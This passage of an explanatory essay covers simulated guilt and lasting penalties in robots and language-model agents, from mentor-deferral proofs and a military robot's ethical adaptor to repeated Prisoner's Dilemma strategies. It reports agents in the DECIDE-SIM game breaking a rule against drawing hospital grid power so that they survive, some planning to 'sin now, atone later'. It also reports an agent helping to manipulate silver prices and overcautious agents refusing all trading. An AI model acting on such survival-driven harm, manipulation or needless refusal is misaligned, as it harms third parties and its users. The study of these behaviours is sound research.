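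The loss from testing is small only because a harm counts for just 10. If the harm is a broken foot, the robot needs a safer test, such as driving the aisle at walking pace or at night. These tests are less informative, because a quiet trip at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of what happens when people are picking stock. Injured animals face a similar choice. In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) treat an injury as something the animal can't observe directly and has to infer. Rest protects the injured part while it heals, but the animal may have to probe it to find out whether it has healed.

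*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) formally measures how much this caution limits a controller. A controller that doesn't know which of two descriptions of its world is true can stay safe by taking only steps that leave a safe way to continue, whichever is true. The measure is the gap between what it can achieve this way and what it could have achieved if it had known the truth. The gap may be small for a robot that can look into the aisle from the entrance and back out. But if the robot can learn whether the aisle is safe only by driving through it, no completely safe test exists.

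### Learning from others

Agents can also share their results. If 100 agents each try the risky action once and pool the outcomes, the average will be negative only if at least 17 of them suffer harm, which has a 2% chance. With ten agents, two harms are enough, and the chance is 26%. Pooling therefore removes most of the effect of early luck without any agent taking the risk twice.

Sharing experience works only if the agents are alike. One robot with a slipping wheel may lead the whole fleet to avoid a safe aisle, or a robot with bad brakes may treat an aisle as safe because robots with good brakes had no trouble there. A large group can also fall into the trap together. Denrell gives the example of online reviews, where customers avoid a badly reviewed product, so nobody writes the reviews that would correct its rating. If the whole fleet abandons an aisle as soon as the shared average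 turns negative, the fleet has the same problem as a single robot, though its average is much less likely to turn negative by chance.

Designers who share results among robots should leave any added penalty for past harm out of the shared record. The record should show that one person was injured in 100 trips down the aisle. If it also includes an extra penalty of 10 for each injury, every robot will overestimate the danger, including those that have never hurt anyone.

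### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can instead leave risky trials to someone it trusts. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but which believes that a huge loss, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its forecast of future reward drops to −1 or below, a mentor, who can be a person or a trusted AI system, chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from what they do, but these takeovers become less frequent over time.

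Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees:

- **Capability.** The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. Over T steps, the number on which it falls noticeably short grows barely faster than T^(2/3), so as a share of all steps it shrinks towards zero.
- **Safety.** Take any event that a short computer program can recognise. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause it. Each extra bit in the length of the program doubles the L required.

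The random takeovers could free an agent from the avoidance trap, because a mentor who drives through the aisle gives the agent evidence it would never have collected itself. The agent learns nothing about the aisle if the mentor avoids it too, and harmless new actions remain off limits until a mentor tries them.

The schedule in the proof would also keep the mentors busy for so long that a human couldn't do the job. If no takeover is under way at step t, a new one starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a takeover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the agent then acts for itself for about 100 steps on average before the next one, so the mentors are in charge roughly 70% of the time. Around the billionth step, they are still in charge about a quarter of the time.

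No one can build this exact agent either, because its forecasts aren't computable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines when an approximate forecaster would still hand over control at the right moments. Its reward forecast can be off by up to L + 1 times the error in its probabilities. If L is 1,000 and the probabilities may be off by 1%, the reward forecast could be off by about 10, which is far too much for a threshold of −1 to be reliable. A larger L strengthens the safety guarantee but requires a more accurate forecaster.

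### When to stay away for good

Sometimes an agent should never try again. Suppose the shelving above an aisle has a 5% chance of being so weak that the robot's next trip will bring it down and kill someone. The designers count a death as a loss of 10,000, so the trip has an expected loss of 500. If the shelving is sound, every later trip saves 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, those savings are worth at most 300, and a 95% chance of them is worth at most 285. This is less than the expected loss, so the robot should stay out of the aisle permanently.

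The answer depends heavily on how much the future counts. With a discount factor of 0.999, the chance of all those savings would be worth 2,850, and the robot would drive in. Designers who don't want a person's life to depend on the third decimal place of the discount factor should forbid the trip. They can still send an engineer to inspect the shelves. If that costs 50, it is worth doing under either discount factor, and they can lift the ban if the shelves are sound.

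The robot should stay out because of the state of the shelving and the size of the loss, and the same reasons apply to a robot that has never hurt anyone. They don't require an extra penalty for past harm, or a first accident. Krypotos and colleagues point out that an animal in the wild may not survive its first encounter with a predator, so it can't rely on learning from experience, and that people learn to avoid some things by watching others or being told. A robot's designers can likewise put the ban in place before its first trip.

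## What happens when robots and language-model agents are given simulated guilt?

Simulated guilt is an internal variable that rises after a violation, or text that the software adds after one, to influence the agent's later choices. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything. Simulated guilt begins only after something has gone wrong, whereas a ban can keep a robot out of an aisle before anyone gets hurt there. In one military robot, it was a number that switched off weapons. In language-model agents, it is usually a sentence or a story added to the prompt.

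### A military robot that loses its weapons

In 2009, Georgia Tech roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam introduced an early version of simulated guilt, which they called the ethical adaptor. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe how it works alongside a separate program in the robot's software, the ethical governor, which checks each proposed strike against the laws of war and the mission's rules and blocks any that break them. The adaptor deals with strikes that pass this check but turn out worse than expected.

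After each strike, the robot compares the damage it predicted with the damage that its sensors and people on the ground report. It then adds to its guilt:

added guilt = a × (weighted damage + operator criticism − θ)

Here θ (theta) is a threshold that the designers set for each robot, and *a* is 1 when the mission's military necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high. In the weighted damage, each civilian casualty counts as 1. Each level by which the robot underestimated civilian casualties counts as 50, and each level by which it underestimated damage to civilian buildings counts as 25. Any casualty on the robot's own side sets its guilt to the maximum.

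In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter patrolled two zones with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombed its first target after estimating that it would harm no civilians, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The mission had medium necessity, so the added guilt was 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100.

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. The helicopter's guilt was now above the threshold for bombs, so it could no longer use them and attacked its next target with missiles. That strike also caused more civilian casualties than predicted. The helicopter's guilt reached 100 and the adaptor switched off all its weapons, although it could still have flown reconnaissance.

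Guilt can't fall during a mission. The helicopter gets its weapons back only if an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility, or after a review when it returns. Arkin and colleagues wanted that review to produce new prohibitions for later missions but had not built this part.

The simulation shows that the software follows the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule saves lives. Arkin and colleagues say they chose all the numbers arbitrarily. Still, the example shows how much this kind of guilt depends on forecasting errors. Almost all of the 57.75 came from the helicopter's bad forecast. If it had predicted the deaths and damage correctly, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the strike would have added only 1.5, and it would have taken 67 such strikes to reach 100.

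A bad forecast is a sensible reason to take away a helicopter's bombs, but that reason applies equally to every other helicopter with the same forecasting software, including those whose strikes happened to go well. The adaptor also leaves the software unchanged, so the next forecast can be wrong in the same way.

Scaling guilt by the mission's importance is harder to defend as a model of guilt. The same strike would have added 77 to the guilt value on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity. In Williams's account, a claim still stands when a more important one outweighs it, so the families of the two civilians have the same complaint however important the target was.

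Lasting penalties can give an agent an incentive to hide the damage it causes. The design does avoid this problem, because guilt limits what the helicopter may do and isn't part of a reward it tries to maximise. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work to remorse and compassion in robots that care for children and old people.

### Four agents and a forbidden power supply

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave language models simulated guilt in a survival game called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of the same model each control an agent for 13 turns. An agent uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down if it runs out. It can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, that using it directly harms people, and that doing so is forbidden.

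Under scarcity, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to last the game. The battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5. Under abundance, each agent starts with 30 and needs nothing more.

Mohammadi and Yavari call their guilt variable cortisol, after the stress hormone. It is a harm trace that rises by 10 when an agent takes power from the grid and falls by 1 per turn. For about three turns after a violation, the agent reads in its prompt that it feels "a strong sense of guilt" and has "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second variable, for satisfaction, rises when an agent gives or receives power or joins others at a discussion table. In one version of the system, a memory of each violation and the guilt that followed stays in the prompt after the guilt has faded.

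Mohammadi and Yavari tested the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, which had among the highest violation rates of the 11 models they had tried. Under scarcity, Gemini's agents took power from the grid on 69% of their turns without the variables and 15% with them.

For comparison, some agents had no variables but had instructions from the start saying that they would feel guilty after using the grid and would want to put it right. The table gives the average number of violations per game, over ten games:

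| Version | Gemini, scarcity | Gemini, abundance | Qwen, scarcity | Qwen, abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt or satisfaction | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Instructions alone | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Variables | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Variables and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Under scarcity, the variables did much better than the instructions for Qwen but only slightly better for Gemini. Under abundance, the instructions did better for both models, probably because they are there from the first turn, while the guilt message can't appear until an agent has already used the grid.

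Under scarcity, guilt accounted for most of the reduction in violations. Agents with only the guilt variable averaged about 9 violations in both models, while those with only the satisfaction variable averaged 33.1 in Gemini and 20.3 in Qwen. Mohammadi and Yavari describe this pattern as consistent across all scenarios and models, but under abundance, Qwen's agents averaged about as few violations with satisfaction alone (4.3) as with guilt alone (3.9).

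The experiment shows that a guilt message can reduce pointless harm, but not that it would restrain an agent that still had something to gain. Under scarcity, Qwen's four guilty agents with memory averaged 3.9 violations between them, or about one each. A single violation gives an agent 20 units in total, more than enough for the whole game, so the guilty agents stopped when they no longer needed the grid. Agents without the variables went back eight or nine times each and hoarded power. Testing whether guilt restrains agents that still need power would require a grid that supplied perhaps one unit at a time.

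Some models barely used the grid even without simulated guilt. In that condition, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged one violation in ten games under scarcity, but its agents failed to share the battery properly, and only 45% of them survived.

### "Sin now, atone later"

Agents given only the instructions often planned their amends before doing anything wrong. One Gemini agent decided to take power from the grid and then "alleviate my guilt by transferring power to another agent". Mohammadi and Yavari call this transactional morality, or "sin now, atone later". The agent treats guilt as a predictable consequence that it can relieve afterwards.

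The warehouse robot that planned ahead had the same incentive when repairs were easy, and amends were easy in DECIDE-SIM too. Under scarcity, Gemini agents given only instructions took about 85 units of power from the grid per game and gave about 19 to one another, so the hospitals got nothing back. The game has no action that returns power to the grid, so no agent could make amends to the people it had harmed.

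Mohammadi and Yavari argue that the variables prevent this kind of planning because guilt comes only after the act. That can be true only of the first violation, because an agent that has seen the message once, especially one with a memory of it, can expect it next time. The planning also seems to have made little difference to how often Gemini's agents used the grid, since they averaged 8.5 violations with the instructions and 8.2 with the variables.

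The agents with instructions transferred power more often than those with the variables, in both models and at every level of resources. Mohammadi and Yavari report that the variables increased cooperative behaviour by more than 1,000%, but their score mostly counts messages and invitations. Gemini's score under scarcity rose from 0.2 to 10.94, of which messages and invitations made up 10.9. Transfers rose from none to 2.3 per game. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of agents in strategic games, separates the language of an apology from the action that follows it, and DECIDE-SIM needed to separate talk from transfers in the same way.

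### Guilt, or a cue to make amends?

Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment can't separate the effect of guilt from the effect of a cue to make amends. They say that the agents discovered apologies and transfers without any explicit instruction, but the guilt message includes a phrase about an impulse to rectify the mistake, and the memories repeat it. A language model may treat that phrase as a suggestion about what to do next.

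The message probably did more than supply information, because agents without it could already see recent events and the group's total number of violations. A better test would compare the full message with one that mentions only the guilt and another that mentions only the impulse to repair the damage. If the impulse-only message reduced violations as much as the full one, designers could leave out the guilt and tell the agent to repair the damage.

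Emotional words alone may affect a model's moral judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines stories in which the narrator expresses an emotion not directly connected to the act being judged. Negative emotions lowered models' ratings of how acceptable the act was by up to 1.15 points on a seven-point scale. If guilt works the same way, it may make an agent disapprove of harmless actions as well as harmful ones.

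The effect on ratings was weaker in more capable models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B are now far behind the leading models, and nobody seems to have repeated the DECIDE-SIM guilt experiment on current ones. The same message might change current models' behaviour less, or they might commit fewer violations even without it.

### Numbers and stories as records of loss

Mopgar's Emotional Cost Functions are a more elaborate kind of simulated guilt. When an agent causes a loss, the software prompts the language model to describe what happened, work out what it means for the agent, and write a first-person account of suffering, which becomes part of the story in the agent's prompt. Before each reply, the agent must write down how its past losses still affect it, imagine the worst outcome, and rate its dread. The software then updates the story.

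In the trading test, agents had lost $8,000 on one trade and $30,000 on another. Mopgar varied how the software recorded those losses, then offered each agent a very risky trade and a moderate one. The table also includes agents with no losses, from a companion test. Each result covers ten runs:

| Record of losses | Very risky trade | Moderate trade |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | Reduced position 9, refused 1 | Reduced position 9, full position 1 |
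| Penalty numbers | Refused 10 | Refused 9, reduced position 1 |
| Plain description | Refused 10 | Reduced position 10 |
| Story of suffering | Refused 10 | Reduced position 9, refused 1 |

Mopgar concludes that penalty numbers make an agent avoid all risks, while suffering teaches it to tell one risk from another. But agents given the plain description did at least as well as agents given the story of suffering. On the moderate trade, agents given the story behaved almost exactly like agents that had never lost anything.

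The records differed in information as well as emotion. The numerical one gave the two amounts, penalties of 0.08 and 0.30, and the total loss. The plain description included the trades and the reasons they failed. A rising technology stock had reversed, and a biotech company's drug trial had failed. An agent that knew this could see that the moderate trade, in energy, carried neither danger. An agent with only the numbers knew that it had traded twice and lost both times. Under the warehouse robot's rule for short records, its estimated chance of another loss would be 3 in 4, so refusing was reasonable.

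Also, the "numerical" agent was a language model that read the penalties as text, not a reinforcement learning agent trained to avoid them, so its refusals aren't evidence of how agents behave after training on penalties. A fairer test of numbers against stories would tell both agents what caused their losses, or tell neither.

Mopgar repeated the comparison with agents that moderate online content. Each agent had once removed accurate journalism and once allowed medical advice that put someone in hospital. In three of five runs, the numerical agent flagged a harmless soup recipe that contained a joking health claim. The agents with the plain description and the story of suffering both allowed it every time. On a doubtful article about statins, a type of heart medicine, the agent with the plain description made the same decision in all five runs, while the agent with the story made it in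 three. In both domains, an account of what went wrong seems to be the useful part.

### Stories written after bad luck

A written account can also preserve a chance result. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 current language models. Each model had to choose between two tools for a routine job, such as sending invoices. A log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool showed that one worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. On the previous run, an agent had sensibly used the better tool, but the tool had failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh copy of the model read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool.

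The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The log and the news of the failure were the same in both cases. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log didn't state that failures were independent, which made it reasonable to suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. When the log stated that failures were independent, the effect was about 4 points.

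The effect varied widely between models and was large in some, up to 35 percentage points. Six models showed it clearly, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more, but not a smaller one.

The models chose the worse tool less often when Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing the lesson. They chose it 7.5% of the time when he told them to judge the decision by what the agent had known at the time. The rate fell to 3.1% when he gave them the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and let them say that nothing needed to change.

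These failures harmed nobody, and each model read only one lesson. But Nakayashiki's experiment is much larger than Mopgar's, with about 90,000 answers, and it shows that models with plenty of numerical evidence sometimes let one vivid failure override it. Mopgar's numerical agent had no information about what caused its losses. A record of the robot's accident should therefore include both the likely cause and the number of safe trips through the aisle.

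Keeping failures in the prompt can also make an agent less successful. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated household tasks. They held the agent's situation and number of remaining actions constant, then added either past failures or neutral text of equal length to the prompt. The failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did, and deleting existing failures helped. The effect is small, but it may recur on every task for an agent that, like Mopgar's, carries its whole history into every prompt.

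A story can also influence tasks unrelated to the original event. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), memories of users who wanted emotional support led agents to miss mathematical errors. They also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 favour a user's weaker poems 55% of the time, up from 21%. An agent that remembers a distressed user may stay gentle with people who need correction. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the full record outside the prompt and retrieving it only when a similar situation comes up.

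### Well calibrated or too worried?

Mopgar also tested how an agent's dread changes as losses build up in a simulated crisis-support service. In each test, the agent talked with Priya, a fictional teacher who had had a difficult year but had a supportive partner and wasn't in crisis. She sent the same four messages each time, and the agent rated its dread after each one. Counting low as 0 and medium as 1, its average rating was 0.25 before it had lost anybody.

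Then another user went silent in the middle of a conversation, and the agent's average for Priya rose to 0.75. It stayed there after three more losses, including a death. Next, three people told the agent that it had helped them, one during the conversation and two when they returned later, and its average fell to 0.50. A copy that had three neutral conversations stayed at 0.75.

The lasting increase came from the agent's ratings of Priya's first two messages. It rated her message about her partner as medium both before any loss and afterwards. These ratings don't fit Mopgar's explanation, which is that the increase was calibration. On that reading, the first loss made the agent doubt whether her partner's support was enough, and the agent learned how much concern a person like Priya deserves.

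The agent still distinguished between people, which is better evidence of calibration. Jamie, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, received an average rating of 1.40 after the four losses and 1.50 after the good experiences. The gap between Jamie's and Priya's average ratings widened from 0.65 to 1.00, whereas an agent overwhelmed by dread would have rated everyone high.

The alternative is that the agent had become too vigilant. Priya was in no more danger than before, so the agent should have worried more about her only if it had learned something from the earlier losses about people in her position. One user's unexplained silence is weak evidence about such people. If the ratings had followed the evidence, a death would probably have changed them more than a silence did, but it didn't change them at all.

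In an earlier conversation, Mopgar's agent had become so careful after the death of a user named Elena that the next user, Mark, asked whether it was listening. He stayed after it admitted it was afraid of losing him, but he left unsure whether the conversation had helped. The agent's burden got in the way of the help Mark had come for, and Mopgar accepts that the agent's caution was sometimes excessive.

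Mild excess vigilance seems the more likely explanation for Priya too, but the evidence is weak. Mopgar ran the test once, and moving a single message from low to medium changes the average by 0.25, so the whole recovery comes from one rating. The recovery does suggest that the dread could respond to good outcomes, unlike the worry in scrupulosity, which evidence doesn't relieve. Settling this would require many users whose later outcomes were known. Mopgar could then compare the agent's dread with how often people like Priya came to harm, and check whether its replies helped them.

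Mopgar also compared the full system with an ordinary language model that had a plain account of the same four losses. The ordinary model averaged 1.00 for Priya and the full system averaged 0.75, again a difference of one message. In a conversation with a third person, who resembled several of the people the agent had lost, the full system produced ten phrases that related its reaction to its own past, while the ordinary model produced none. But the full system's prompt includes a question about what the agent is carrying, so this count partly measures whether the agent answered it.

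### Blame in words and inside the network

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity instead of adding text about guilt. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation based on a real lawsuit over the price of silver. Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, traded for one bank while another bank asked it to help manipulate the price. Some of the trades would have lost clients money by triggering their automatic orders.

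When the other bank used neutral wording, the agent traded as requested 5% of the time. When the other bank added that both banks were losing money and that the agent had to change that, the rate rose to 33%, and clients' losses over ten runs rose from $0.76 million to $2.81 million. The blame made the agent more willing to cause harm because it concerned the agent's failure to help its partner rather than the damage to its clients. A designer who adds guilt to an agent therefore has to specify whom the agent has let down.

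Margolin then measured how the model's internal activity differed between reading phrases that evoke blame and reading neutral text, and added that difference to the model's activity while the agent was trading. When Margolin added it throughout a run, the agent refused all 30 requests, usually calling them illegal or threatening to report them. Without it, the agent refused 3 of 30. But when Margolin added it only for one direct request in an otherwise ordinary run, the agent made the harmful trade in 9 of 10 tries, compared with 1 of 10 without it.

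So with the same internal state, the agent always refused in one test and almost always complied in the other. Margolin suggests that the conversation history explains the difference, because a state that lasts the whole run also shapes the agent's earlier replies, which it then rereads. The single-request result wasn't specific to blame, since a state derived from phrases about gains led to the trade 10 times out of 10. The full-run test covered only five runs per state, and Margolin chose where in the network to add the states after seeing earlier results. Even the refusals may not have reflected good judgement, because in some of them the agent announced that it was stopping all trading, which would also prevent it from serving its clients.

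Guilty language is not a reliable sign that an agent is responding to harm. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a direction associated with pain and asked it to complete the words "I feel:". The prompts were neutral and the model had harmed nobody, but at the strongest setting all ten completions included words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless", compared with none without the push.

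*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) distinguishes between past events that have become part of an agent's values and its model of itself, and events that the software retrieves as context. Mopgar's stories and DECIDE-SIM's memories are context. If an engineer pasted the guilty agent's story into the prompt of a copy that had never hurt anyone, the copy would have the same reasons to write about its guilt and to avoid the same trades. Designers would therefore have to consult the log to find out which agent owes the victim something.

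## Does guilt help agents that deal with one another?

A guilt message in a prompt changes what one agent does. When agents meet again and again, a cost that one of them bears can also change how the others treat it. Suppose two warehouse robots from rival companies keep meeting at the entrance to a narrow aisle, and each can wait its turn or push in. Game theorists call this a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with waiting as cooperation and pushing in as defection. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments around 1980:

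| | Robot B cooperates | Robot B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Robot A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single meeting, a robot does better by defecting whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Robots that expect to meet again can make each move depend on earlier ones, and their designers have to decide how long a defection should affect later moves.

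### One accident, round by round

A strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Contrite tit-for-tat also tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Contrite tit-for-tat punishes a player in bad standing, but if its own standing is bad, it cooperates and lets the other player punish it.

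Suppose both robots use the same strategy, and in round 2 robot B's brakes slip and it rolls into the aisle out of turn. The table gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (accident) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 4 | D, D | C, D | C, C |
| 5 | D, D | D, C | C, C |
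| Average payoff from round 4 on | 1 each | 2.5 each | 3 each |

Under all three strategies, A punishes B's slip by defecting in round 3. Under grim trigger, both then defect forever, because each treats the other's first defection as unforgivable. Under tit-for-tat, B retaliates for the punishment, A retaliates for that, and they take turns forever. Under contrite tit-for-tat, B accepts that its slip justified the punishment, so it doesn't retaliate, and both go back to cooperating.

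In a game of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament, each robot would score 453 points without an accident. With this accident, each would score 452 under contrite tit-for-tat and 156 under grim trigger. If one move in 100 went wrong, about 95% of grim-trigger pairs would have at least one accident by the end of the game.

The round that B gives up is a small lasting cost. B learned nothing from the slip about when to wait, and it would be just as willing to cooperate without the punishment. For a robot that plans alone, a lasting cost does nothing that a one-off fine couldn't. Here it is useful because it affects A, which gets back 2 of the 3 points it lost and has no reason to continue the feud.

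A also doesn't need to know whether B pushed in by mistake or on purpose. A deliberate defection gains B 2 points but then loses it 3 in the round of punishment, so a patient robot won't try it.

### What permanent punishment adds

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in less favourable conditions than any other strategy, as Axelrod (2000) acknowledges in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. With the payoffs above, a robot that defects on purpose against grim trigger gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so grim trigger deters it if its discount factor is above 1/2. One round of punishment deters it only if its discount factor is above 2/3, because the 3 points it loses come a round later.

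So permanent punishment helps only with robots whose discount factor is between 1/2 and 2/3. For a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99, one round of punishment is enough, and further rounds only increase the losses from accidents.

Grim trigger did badly in both of Axelrod's tournaments, even though neither included accidents. It came 7th of 14 entries in one and 52nd of 62 in the other, where it ranked last among the 39 entries that were never the first to defect. Some opponents were programmed to defect occasionally to test whether the other player would retaliate. Grim trigger couldn't signal beforehand that its retaliation would be permanent, so these tests ended cooperation for the rest of the game.

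### Tournaments with mistakes

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the second tournament's original code and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. When they gave each move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, it fell to 28th of 63 strategies, and the overall rate of cooperation dropped from 75% to 65%. They note that this test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them.

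Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared strategies designed to handle mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat did best against players that had adapted to mistakes. A generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, was highly effective against players that hadn't.

This may be because contrition can only end feuds that the contrite robot started. If a contrite robot defects by mistake against an ordinary tit-for-tat robot, it accepts one round of punishment and cooperation resumes. If the tit-for-tat robot makes the mistake, the contrite robot punishes it, the tit-for-tat robot retaliates, and the feud continues.

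Generosity works whichever player defected by mistake, but a robot that is too generous can be exploited. If it forgives a share q of defections, a deliberate defector gains 2 and can expect to lose only 3(1 − q) in the next round. Once q passes a third, occasional defection becomes profitable even for a very patient opponent. Contrition doesn't have this weakness, because it punishes every unjustified defection.

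### When each side blames the other

Contrite tit-for-tat works only if the players agree about what happened. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that when both players use it, it recovers from mistaken actions much better than tit-for-tat, but it is vulnerable to mistaken perceptions. Suppose two robots meet at an aisle, and each one's sensors show that it arrived first and the other pushed in. Both think they are in good standing, so each punishes the other until the other accepts the punishment. Neither accepts it, so they keep punishing each other indefinitely.

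Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, see the same pattern between states that blame each other for starting a conflict. In their simulated tournaments, strategies that required atonement did worse than those that didn't. One successful strategy returns to cooperation after a round in which both sides punish each other, regardless of who started it. Another retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row.

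This is good evidence against requiring an admission of fault before reconciliation when the facts are in dispute. The other remedy is to settle the facts. Boyd and Mathew (2021) modelled players who can take a disagreement to a third party, and found that cooperation can survive frequent perception errors if the arbitrator is moderately accurate, even if it is costly or biased. The warehouse could mount a camera above the aisle and give both robots the same footage.

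### Guilt that the agent imposes on itself

In contrite tit-for-tat, the other player punishes the wrongdoer. Researchers including Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and Tom Lenaerts have studied agents that punish themselves. In their models, an agent's guilt rises by 1 each time it does something it considers wrong. When the guilt reaches a threshold, the agent has to give up some of its payoff to reduce it, and may also change its behaviour.

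In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) asked when agents with guilt would spread through a population that also contains agents without it. In their basic set-up, 100 agents play ten-round games in pairs. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Agents tend to copy those with higher payoffs, and occasionally one switches strategy at random.

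Every guilt-prone agent in the model starts by defecting and incurs a guilt cost each time it feels guilty about a defection. Once they feel guilty, some agents cooperate for the rest of the game, while others keep defecting and incur the cost again each round. Cimpeanu and colleagues distinguish non-social guilt, which an agent feels whatever its partner feels, from social guilt, which it feels only when its partner feels guilty too. Social guilt has an extra cost because the agent has to find out what its partner feels.

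The model's rules give these totals over ten rounds, with a guilt cost of 1 and free monitoring:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms, non-social guilt | Defects, no guilt | −10 | 18 |
| Reforms, social guilt | Defects, no guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Reforms, social guilt | Reforms, social guilt | 8 | 8 |
| Reforms, social guilt | Feels guilty, keeps defecting | −10 | 8 |

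The top row shows why guilt can be a handicap. The agent incurs a guilt penalty for its one defection, then cooperates nine times with a partner that always defects. In populations where anyone can meet anyone, non-social guilt didn't survive. Social guilt protects the agent because it sees no guilt in the defector, so it keeps defecting too.

### How much guilt should cost

Social guilt spread when monitoring others reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, and cooperation was highest when guilt reduced the payoff by about 1, the same amount as cooperating did. If guilt takes away less than that, an agent does better to keep defecting and accept the loss each time, much like the language-model agents that planned to "sin now, atone later".

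Guilt fails to sustain cooperation when its penalty is too high. Agents that always cooperate never incur the penalty, so they do better than agents that defect once and reform. As the penalty rises, these cooperators replace the guilt-prone agents. But they have no defence against defectors, which then take over.

The monitoring cost must also be low. In a population split equally between agents with social guilt and guilt-free defectors, the agents with guilt do better only if the guilt cost plus 11 times the monitoring cost is less than 9. With a guilt cost of 1, the monitoring cost has to be less than about 0.73 each time. Even then, agents that skip monitoring do slightly better than those that monitor, as long as everyone around them feels guilt. This lets defectors spread again, so the population can cycle between these strategies.

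The result changed when Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid where each dealt only with its four neighbours. When the monitoring cost was low, social guilt now dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8. They then tried networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had many connections. When cooperation was worth 4 to the partner instead of 2, even non-social guilt became common, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters and mostly met each other.

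Guilt that takes no account of the partner could therefore work for a robot that deals only with others of its own fleet, but a robot that meets strangers would need to take its partner into account. Designers can also do better than any agent in this model, where there are no accidents and every guilt-prone agent begins with a deliberate wrong. They could build a robot that cooperates from the start and needs to make amends only when it causes harm by accident.

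The bottom row of the table matters most for software, because a language model can write an apology with almost no effort. An agent that feels guilty and keeps defecting exploits a partner with social guilt just as thoroughly as a guilt-free defector exploits one with non-social guilt. The only difference is that the guilty agent loses 1 in every round, which reduces its total from 18 to 8. If it could display guilt without that loss, it would keep all 18.

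### Apologies between language models

*From Apology to Action*, published in November 2026, tested whether language models' apologies predict what the models do next. It covers 8,640 games with four models: GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to keep its penalty low. In the main version, both agents got a penalty of 2 if they both cooperated and 6 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10.

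The researchers made up the result of the previous round and described it to both agents. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral also apologised when it was the victim. In all 30 games where Mistral did this and the agents knew only the latest round, both sides apologised and then both defected.

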